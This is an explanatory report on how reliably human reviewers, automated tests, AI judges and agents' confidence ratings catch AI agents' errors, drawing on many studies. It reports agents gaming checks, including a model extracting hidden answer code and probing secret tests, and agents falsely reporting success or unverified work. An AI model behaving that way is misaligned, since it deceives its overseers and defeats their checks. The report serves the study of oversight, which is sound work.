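People checking AI output can catch far fewer than 80% of its errors. *EduPanel* (2026) tested checking with a system of three AI agents that rates videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in some of the ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. If a low agreement score counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With an agent that fails half the time, 38% of the work accepted at those rates would be bad.

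The 44% depends on how the researchers defined disagreement. A looser definition would have counted more catches and more false alarms. But the experts also seldom acted on their doubts. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% when the AI was right.

People did badly on hard questions too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, where human help was most needed. The model had answered 76 of them wrongly, and people who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

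In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The participants knew such agents well and ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, 16 ended with a wrong result. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, and they did not measure how often the agent would have failed alone, so the results don't show what share of its failures the participants caught.

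Even people whose job is to label runs as successes or failures make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 apparently successful runs from a human-labelled collection and judged 8 (27%) to be failures. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 44%. In one of the 8, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

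*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports the lowest figures, from a team of one person and several AI agents that ran X-ray experiments. In three experiments, the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents working under the team's lead agent. The figures understate what a person could catch alone, because the agents often found errors themselves first. The agents tended to diagnose problems from code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense.

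None of these studies planted bugs in AI-written programs or mistakes in contracts, diagnoses or accounts. Their detection rates suggest that 80% is optimistic for subtle errors, but a law firm can't use them to predict how many of an agent's mistakes its lawyers would catch.

### Indirect evidence from software

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* offers some indirect evidence from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. Reviewers seem to be paying less attention to each line in both groups.

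Less attention hasn't clearly led to more bugs, though. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced known bugs back to the changes that introduced them. In every quarter, accepted changes written by agents introduced these bugs less often than human changes did, although the difference was statistically significant in only one. He et al. also found no sign of a sudden drop in quality at the company they studied.

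These results are weak evidence of what share of failures a reviewer catches, because developers may have removed most failures before submitting the code, and nobody can trace a bug that has gone unnoticed.

### Why agents' failures are hard to see

A person who cannot do a job usually leaves visible signs, such as a half-empty page or a question to a colleague. An agent can fail and still deliver a complete, well-written document, so the reviewer has to find the mistake in the content.

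The agent's own report can also mislead the person checking. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant using Magentic-UI to put a pizza in an online shopping cart added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. In an example from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent found the right essay title, but its record did not support its claim to have independently verified seven talks and every condition of the question. Someone who checked only whether the title was correct would have missed the false claim and might have trusted the same claim next time.

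Records of an agent's steps often contain the evidence a reviewer needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of failed runs, something earlier in the record contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. But a reviewer has to find the contradiction in a long series of actions, screenshots and explanations. Participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found such records repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else.

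It also isn't obvious what a reviewer should look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* classed 44 runs as failures of verification, in which a checking step had approved something wrong. Sixteen of these began with a wrong decision and another 16 with a fabrication, while the rest began with information garbled between agents, a misread observation or a faulty instruction. A reviewer has to trace a claim to its source to catch a fabrication, and compare the task the agent carried out with the user's original request to catch a faulty instruction.

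Many reviewers never open the material that contains the error. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. An AI had found a mistake in one paper's raw code that might invalidate the paper's core data, and an expert said a human reviewer would not have opened that code. Another expert, who hadn't read all the code, thought the AI was right about a missing check but couldn't be sure.

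Human work contains plenty of hidden mistakes too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 published AI papers, more than four per paper, though they considered only 86 of them more substantial. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI mistakes could be harder to catch for two reasons. They may not resemble the human mistakes that reviewers have learned to recognise. And if developers train a model on human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people approve of. This argument is plausible but hasn't been backed by a measurement here. It suggests that a reviewer's record with human work may overstate how well they will catch an agent's mistakes.

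### When failures become rare

A better agent fails less often, which can make the reviewer less watchful. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the reviewer catches 80% of its failures, 2% of the accepted work is bad. If the reviewer comes to expect good results and catches only 50% of failures, the share rises to 5%. That is still better than the 17% that results from 50% success and 80% detection. However, a reviewer who caught 95% of the failures at 50% success would already be accepting only 5% bad work, so a better agent would not improve the quality of accepted work if detection then fell to 50%.

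The employer might not notice that the reviewer is missing failures. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the reviewer catches half of the failures, the reviewer rejects 5 results in 100. A perfect reviewer would also reject 5 in 100 if the agent succeeded 95% of the time. A fall in rejections can therefore mean that the agent has improved, that the reviewer has stopped checking properly, or both.

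Psychologists have studied this loss of watchfulness mostly in visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Because targets were 50 times rarer, the share of pictures passed as empty that actually contained a target still fell, from 6.5% to 0.3% by the formula above. If people had still missed only 7% of targets, it would have fallen to 0.07%.

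Experts miss failures too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%. Knowing they were in a study may explain part of the difference.

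These experiments are only partly encouraging for an agent that fails half the time. Its failures are as common as targets were in the easier condition, but each particular kind of mistake can still be rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items caught 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who rejects dozens of an agent's invoices for wrong totals may still overlook the one with a stranger's bank account number.

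Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues mainly blame wandering attention in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), a study of 60 people searching for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when given the chance. If haste is the main cause, letting reviewers withdraw an approval would help more than telling them to concentrate.

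### Complacency and the recruiters

Reviewing an agent's work also differs from searching a picture, because the agent has already offered an answer. People tend to monitor a usually reliable machine less closely, which engineers and psychologists call "automation complacency". Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Someone who supervises many agents at once, as OpenAI's researchers do at peak times, works under those conditions.

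Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether a better AI makes people less careful. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI, and some had a perfect one. Others received recommendations that were right about 75% or 85% of the time, and he told them which. The first 12 applications were practice, and he measured the recruiters' decisions on the other 32.

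| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| Accuracy score, 1 to 10 | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled (derived) | – | about 95% | about 52% |
| Right recommendations overruled (derived) | – | about 31% | about 22% |

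Recruiters with the better AI spent about a third less time on each application and followed the AI's advice more often than recruiters with the weaker one. Their AI made 40% fewer mistakes, but their own decisions were no more accurate, and the difference between the groups in right and wrong decisions could easily be chance. They did slightly worse on the score from 1 to 10, which also accounts for how confident they were, but this result is borderline statistically significant.

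The last two rows follow from the others, because a decision is right if the recruiter either follows a right recommendation or overrules a wrong one. They imply that about 10% of the recommendations recruiters accepted from the better AI were wrong, compared with about 3% from the weaker one. This effect is large, but the estimates may be unreliable, because recruiters followed the weaker AI only 53% of the time. That is oddly low, since two independent judges with 72% and 75% accuracy would agree 61% of the time.

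Recruiters with the better AI were right slightly more often than those without any, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that a better AI is worse than none, which Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes from a popular book by Ethan Mollick. The recruiters would have done even better by always following the AI, which was right 85% of the time on its own. A recruiter choosing whom to interview has a simpler task than someone checking a long report, who may have no opinion of their own to compare with it.

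### Which remedies work?

One remedy is to plant known errors among the results, so that reviewers find failures more often and learn at once when they miss one. This remedy has the best support in research on visual search. Wolfe and other colleagues tried seven remedies in a later study, and only periods of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Those periods also increased false alarms, which in an office would mean rejecting more good work. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not help.

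*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that people missed fewer targets when planted targets were spread evenly through the search and they received feedback. But the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind was planted. Planting wrong totals in an agent's spreadsheets may therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an invented source.

In theory, a second reader should help a great deal. If two people each catch 80% of failures independently, together they catch 96%, and at a 50% success rate the share of accepted work that is bad falls from 17% to 4%. If the second person catches only half of what the first missed, that share falls to 9%. In Wolfe's study of remedies, having two people work together on the same search did not improve detection. But those pairs were not independent, so the result is weak evidence about two reviewers who work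 separately.

Having the same person check again is less promising. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same pictures twice. When a picture contained both a common and a rare target, they missed the same one both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Some targets are hard to see. A second reviewer who has different expertise, or who starts from the source data instead of the agent's report, seems more likely to notice different mistakes.

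Motivation also has some effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of rare ones, although how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that interest in the task itself and false feedback also help, but staff who discovered that their employer had lied about their mistakes might stop trusting any feedback. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes another known remedy for complacency, which is to return the work to the person occasionally. An accountant, for example, might prepare every twentieth report without the agent.

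Reviewers can also check the evidence behind a result instead of judging whether it sounds right. When participants in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues accepted a wrong answer, it was often because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The researchers therefore tested three kinds of summary with 12 people. Participants found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements, fewer with a summary built around citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the process.

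They then built these lessons into a new interface, which showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. With so few participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. When people missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right.

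More hopefully, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that, among the controls it considered, independent judges and fresh checks of the actual state of the files or software could have applied to most of the failures. Opening the shopping cart, for example, would have shown that it held two items, not three. But this was an analysis of past failures, and a check that applied to a failure would not necessarily have caught it.

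Employers can also use planted errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the best estimate is 80%, with a plausible range of about 67% to 89%. If the agent succeeds half the time, that range means 10% to 25% of the work that passes review is bad. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 99% of failures, an employer would have to plant about 300 errors and see the reviewer catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

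## Can retries, automated tests or the agent's own confidence replace a human check?

People check slowly and miss failures, so an employer may prefer to let the agent retry until the result passes an automated test, or to have people review only the results the agent marks as uncertain. Both can save a lot of human time, but only if the test or the agent's confidence separates good results from bad ones.

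### More attempts don't show which one is right

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. It measured how often at least one attempt was correct (pass@k) and, separately, how often a program could pick out a correct attempt. On 128 mathematical word problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% at least once in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. When a program chose the final answer, by taking the most common one or the one a scoring model rated highest, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. On hard problems, the right answer may turn up in only one attempt in a hundred, so choosing the most common answer will miss it.

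Retries worked much better when a program could recognise a correct result. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts. The model is old, but the difference between the two results does not depend on its age. In ordinary work, someone would first have to write equally good tests.

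A formal proof checker such as Lean comes closest to a perfect check. It accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a wrong proof cannot pass. Extra attempts then take only computing time, because nobody has to read the failed ones. If an agent has a 50% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, ten attempts leave about one theorem in a thousand unproved. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

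### Retrying against an imperfect test

Most tests sometimes accept bad work. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this limits what retries can achieve, however many an employer can afford. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *a* the share of correct results the test accepts, and *f* the share of wrong results it accepts. The chance that an accepted result is correct is:

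$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{ap}{ap+f(1-p)}$$

More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing attempt is correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) multiplies these two chances to get the chance of ending up with a correct result. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the matching formula for the chance that the first accepted attempt is wrong.

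When the agent can't solve a task, any result the test accepts is wrong. If the test passes 10% of bad results and the agent gets up to ten attempts, the test will reject all ten on 35% of such tasks (0.9¹⁰) and accept a wrong answer on the other 65%.

The table shows this test applied to the 90 tasks used earlier. The agent always solves 30 of them, never solves another 30, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 30. It stops at the first result the test accepts, and the test never rejects a good result.

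| Check | Attempts allowed | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 10% of bad results | 1 | 45 | 4.5 | 9% |
| Passes 10% of bad results | 3 | 55 | 11 | 16% |
| Passes 10% of bad results | 10 | 57 | 22 | 28% |
| Perfect | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 12 good results and almost 18 bad ones. The later attempts are the most dangerous because the agent has already finished the tasks it can do and is mostly retrying those it can't. If a bad result costs four times what a good one is worth, one attempt yields a net gain equal to 27 good results, while ten yield a net loss equal to 32.

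The 65% figure applies if each new wrong answer has an independent 10% chance of passing the test. If the agent repeats the same mistake, the test gives the same result each time, and the figure stays at about 10%. Real agents will usually fall somewhere between these two cases.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in small programming exercises. They collected at least 200 attempts per exercise from each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and then ran the accepted programs on a much larger set of tests. In one exercise, which asked for the positive numbers in a list, an accepted program turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and for many of these models even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by the stronger GPT-4o. When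 the harm from a bug was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. If bugs were harmful enough, it was better not to use the model.

The experiment used short exercises and older models that could not revise a solution after a failed test. The best number of attempts may therefore be higher for current agents, but the ceiling itself follows from the formula. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu et al., 2025) found a related problem. With few attempts, a search guided by a fallible check did better than plain repeated attempts, but with many it did worse, partly because the check sometimes discarded every path to a right answer.

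Better tests can catch more of an agent's errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) used an AI agent to search for inputs on which competing programs give different outputs, and this exposed wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's whole test suite. An audit described in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in one automatic test suite, of which 24 rejected correct work and only two accepted incorrect work. Part of this imbalance may arise because defects that accept incorrect work are harder to find, since people look into a test that fails their correct program but rarely investigate a pass.

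### Can an AI write the tests?

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write programs to check the results of 222 agent tasks. Each model saw the instructions and the software environment but not the correct answer. The researchers then ran the programs on almost 5,000 prepared results, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to get past the check.

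The programs rejected 79% to 96% of the bad results, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the good ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score in the main comparison, rejecting 95% of the bad results and accepting 67% of the good ones. At those rates, if an agent that fails half the time produced 100 results, the programs would accept about 34 good ones and at most three bad ones. At most 7% of the accepted work would be bad, but 16 good results would be rejected. An agent's real failures may be harder to catch than the prepared ones.

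Retrying often won't help when an automated check wrongly rejects an agent's work, because the check may reject every attempt, however good. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrong rejections came from checking programs that rejected every result for their task. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's program rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that the task allowed.

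The problem was worst for tasks that change records in an app or database, where the models' programs accepted only 28% of good results on average. The figure was 40% for code and 79% for tasks that only require the right function calls. Human-written checks had faults too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of defects in the source benchmarks, including 35 affected by a program that counted skipped tests as passes.

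### AI models as judges

For work that no test covers, companies can ask another model to read the record of the agent's run and judge whether it succeeded. In the best conditions, this works about as well as asking a person. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI verdicts with human ones on 931 runs by smartphone agents, 53% of which had succeeded. The best AI judge matched the final human verdict 90.9% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. If a judge this accurate accepted bad work as often as it rejected good work, about 9% of the work it accepted from an agent that fails half the time would be bad.

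Screenshots of a phone show most of what an agent did, but a customer-service agent can announce a refund that never reached the database, and a judge that reads only the conversation may mark the task as complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied such cases in 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families. In the airline and shop tasks, just under half of the failed runs ended with the agent claiming success.

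Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judge models scored above 0.65 at separating real successes from these silent failures, even with the full task specification. They put too much weight on confident closing messages. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current ones may do better.

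A simple statistical program that counted words and phrases did much better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When both flagged the same number of runs for human review, it found four to eight times as many silent failures as the best judge. However, it had learned from past runs whose true outcome Advani knew, and an employer would have to collect such records for its own work. In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could confirm whether the fault was gone, only 3% of failures were silent. This suggests that checking the state of the system works better than reading the conversation, though the telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

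*OmniStepBench* (2026) reports 143 cases in which a judge gave credit that the evidence did not support, often because it mistook plausible text for completed work. For example, an agent might write what looks like a command without running it. Another AI model identified these cases, so the count is uncertain.

Newer judges can be too strict instead. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gave judges 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones and asked where the mistake was, if there was one. GPT-5.5 found no mistake in 11 of the failed runs. Judges from the GPT-6 family missed only one, but they also reported a mistake in eight of the 10 successful runs. If those small samples were typical, a GPT-6 judge checking 100 results from an agent that fails half the time would accept about 11, including one bad result. Asking where the mistake was may have encouraged the judges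 to report one.

### Several judges can share one mistake

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because models tend to go wrong on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten such judges give about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would give no more than about five. Two judges that each pass 10% of bad results would both pass the same bad result 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but almost 3% of the time with a correlation of 0.21.

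Researchers disagree about whether judges from different companies are more independent than judges from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer had more similar errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges were about as correlated across companies as within them. The studies used different tasks, so both may be right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models shared errors even with a different type of AI judge built for scoring.

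A model that judges an agent's work can make the same mistakes as the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so this problem may be worse when the agent and the judge are both strong. Models also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when the judge had a list of specific requirements to check, and giving the judge more time to reason did not reduce it.

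Asking one judge repeatedly helps only if its mistakes are random. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that if the checks of a result are independent and each is accurate enough, the majority of *N* checks is wrong with a probability of at most *e*^(−*N*/18). That bound falls below 1% at 83 checks. But a model that misreads a report once will probably misread it again. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that if most wrong answers get past most judges, a majority vote accepts more wrong answers than a single verdict does.

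### Passing the test without doing the task

Bad results can pass a check by accident, but agents also look for ways around it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard tools. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

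The model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model.

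An employer that relies on a test alone counts every pass as a success, as in the last row. That row's figure is at least 24 times METR's usual one. Even the figure in the first row may be too high, because undetected cheating still counts as success.

Retries make this worse if the agent can learn from the test between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in some intermediate submissions to reveal what a task's secret tests contained. A company can reduce the risk by keeping its final tests where the agent cannot reach them and withholding their detailed results. METR also believes that the exact wording of the instructions influences how often models cheat.

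### What the agent's confidence is worth

An employer could also ask the agent how likely each result is to be right and have people check only the doubtful ones. Whether this works depends on the agent's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success. When a well-calibrated agent gives results an 80% chance of being right, 80% of them are. Discrimination is how well its ratings separate right results from wrong ones, and researchers usually measure it with the AUROC score.

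Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and gives every result a confidence of 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which results to check. Suppose instead that it rates half of its results at 90% and the other half at 10%, and is still well calibrated. Out of 100 results, the employer can accept the 50 with high ratings, of which 45 are good, and have people check or discard the rest. Then 10% of the accepted work is bad, compared with 50% if the employer accepted everything.

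An agent's confidence ratings can also be useful even if they are badly calibrated. If an agent rated every good result at 99% and every bad one at 95%, it would be far too confident, but an employer who had compared enough past ratings with the outcomes could accept everything rated above 97%.

The next table shows how much different levels of discrimination help when an agent succeeds half the time and the employer accepts only the 20% of results with the highest confidence ratings. It assumes that the confidence ratings of good and bad results are each normally distributed, with the same spread.

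| AUROC | Bad share among the most confident fifth |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1% |

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration, or how closely those ratings match actual success rates, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, or how well the ratings separate successes from failures, had generally improved on τ-bench's airline tasks but not on GAIA's more open-ended questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An employer who looked only at calibration could therefore overestimate how much agents had improved at recognising their failures on open-ended work.

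Agents that write software seem to be poor at both. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then asked a fresh copy of each how likely the finished code was to be right.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
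| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Some of the apparent overconfidence could come from broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI estimates make up about 30% of the benchmark. If all of those tasks rejected correct code, GPT-5.2-Codex would have solved about half of the valid tasks, still well below its predicted 73%. The other two models' predictions would also remain more than 20 percentage points too high.

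The models told successes from failures slightly better when they saw only the task and the existing code than when they also saw the proposed solution, although with 100 tasks this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the problem. Agreement between the models did not make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

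Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat. In one task, the ordinary reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line fix that had in fact failed. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered confidence in good and bad code equally, so its estimates were closer to the actual success rate but no better at telling good code from bad. The other two models showed signs of getting better at telling them apart, at a little over twice the cost per review.

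An agent's confidence ratings can also be no more informative than the number of steps it took. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1's average confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. The researchers also replaced the agents' step-by-step ratings with numbers unrelated to confidence, so the combined score mainly reflected how many steps a run had taken. On one benchmark, this score identified failures about as well as the real ratings did. An employer could therefore start by having a person check unusually long runs, since run length is easy to measure.

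An agent can also decline to give a result. Pan and colleagues argue that it should count as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person. In Advani's customer-service runs, agents reported 44% of their failures. If an agent that fails half the time did the same and never gave up on a task it had completed, the share of bad results among those it delivered would fall from 50% to 36%. Any score for abstaining must also count completed tasks, because an agent that always declined would never deliver a bad result.

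### Which checks can a program take over?

A program can replace the person checking the work when someone can state in advance exactly what a correct result is, and the program can inspect the result itself instead of a description of it. The more retries the agent gets, the stricter the test must be. For the 90 tasks above, keeping bad results to 1% of accepted work requires a test that passes at most about one bad result in 100 if the agent gets one attempt, or one in 550 if it gets ten.

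| Kind of task | What a program can check | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the statement means what was intended |
| Changing a record to a known value, such as a refund | Whether the database now contains that value and nothing else changed | Deciding the right value, if no fixed rule does |
| Software with thorough tests | Whether the program behaves correctly on the tested inputs | Untested behaviour, ease of maintenance and signs of cheating |
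| Reports, research and design | Arithmetic, format and whether cited sources exist | Whether the content is true and useful |

In the first two rows, people can write the statement or rule once and then let the program check each result. Before relying on the program, they should try it on a result they know is correct and on other valid ways of doing the task. These trials would have exposed many of the faulty programs in *VerifierBench*. For software, people can review less as the tests improve, but someone should still read a sample of the accepted results to estimate how many bad ones get through. For reports, research and design, AI judges and confidence ratings can help decide what a person looks at first, but the evidence so far doesn't support accepting an agent's work on that basis alone.

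## What damage can a failed run do before anyone looks?

The checks described so far examine an agent's result after the run ends. They can keep a bad report from reaching a client, but they come too late to stop a payment the agent made halfway through. The damage a failed run does depends largely on what the agent could do before anyone looked, which the failure rate does not measure.

A run that stops with nothing done does the least damage. The user sees an error message or an empty folder and loses only the time it takes to start again or do the job by hand. A silent failure usually does more damage, because people rely on the bad result until someone finds the mistake. A harmful action, such as deleting data, paying the wrong supplier or sending a private file to a stranger, can do even more, because correcting the agent's result does not undo the action.

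Suppose a run that stops costs $10 in staff time, a silent failure costs $200 and a harmful action costs $50,000. The table compares three agents over 1,000 runs.

| Agent | Runs that stop | Silent failures | Harmful actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 50% of the time, always stops | 500 | 0 | 0 | $5,000 |
| Fails 50% of the time, usually stops | 400 | 99 | 1 | $73,800 |
| Fails 10% of the time, never stops | 0 | 99 | 1 | $69,800 |

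Two agents fail 50% of the time, but one's failures cost almost 15 times as much as the other's. The agent that fails only 10% of the time costs 14 times as much as the one that fails half the time but always stops. In each case where a harmful action occurs, the single run containing it accounts for more than two thirds of the total cost.

### Silent failures in later work

The damage from a silent failure grows until someone notices it. If an agent puts a wrong exchange rate into a price list that sales staff use for 20 quotes a day, they will have sent 20 wrong quotes after one working day and 600 after 30. Correcting the rate takes a minute, but someone also has to trace the quotes and contact the customers, and the company may have to honour the quoted prices.

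Mistakes also accumulate when one piece of work draws on several others. Suppose 17% of the accepted results are bad, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who catches 80% of failures. If the mistakes are independent, a report that uses five of these results has a 60% chance of including at least one that is bad.

When agents pass results to other agents, mistakes may spread further because nobody reads the intermediate results. Rabanser and colleagues warn that the other agents may accept a single fabrication as fact and build on it. They leave open the question of when agents amplify each other's mistakes and when agents correct them.

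### Safety requirements in everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful steps separately from wrong results. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as replying to a clinic or planning a trip, based on more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants. The agent has to find the relevant information among typically 188 files, some of them out of date. Each model ran in five scaffolds and at three levels of reasoning effort, and repeated each task three times with the same settings. One model did not run in one of the scaffolds, so there were 53,100 runs in total.

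Correctness requirements concern whether the work is right, and safety requirements concern whether the agent avoided harmful or prohibited steps. A run passes only if it meets all its task's requirements. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. It passed all three identical runs on only 48.8% of tasks, although that share was above half in three of the five scaffolds.

The success rate treats trivial and serious failures alike. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for four people and name the files that settled the choice. In 522 of 531 runs it chose the right restaurant, but 331 runs failed only because the agent left out a source. They received the same grade as a run that would have sent the group to a restaurant closed for a private event. When Koc and colleagues dropped the requirement to name sources, Astra's success rate rose to 70.5%, so about a fifth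 of its failures were of this cheap kind. (A missing source still makes the result harder to check.)

The next table divides all the runs by correctness and safety. It leaves out 11 runs on which the AI judge reached no verdict.

| | Met every safety requirement | Broke at least one safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 23,552 (44%) | 2,589 (5%) |
| Wrong result | 21,197 (40%) | 5,751 (11%) |

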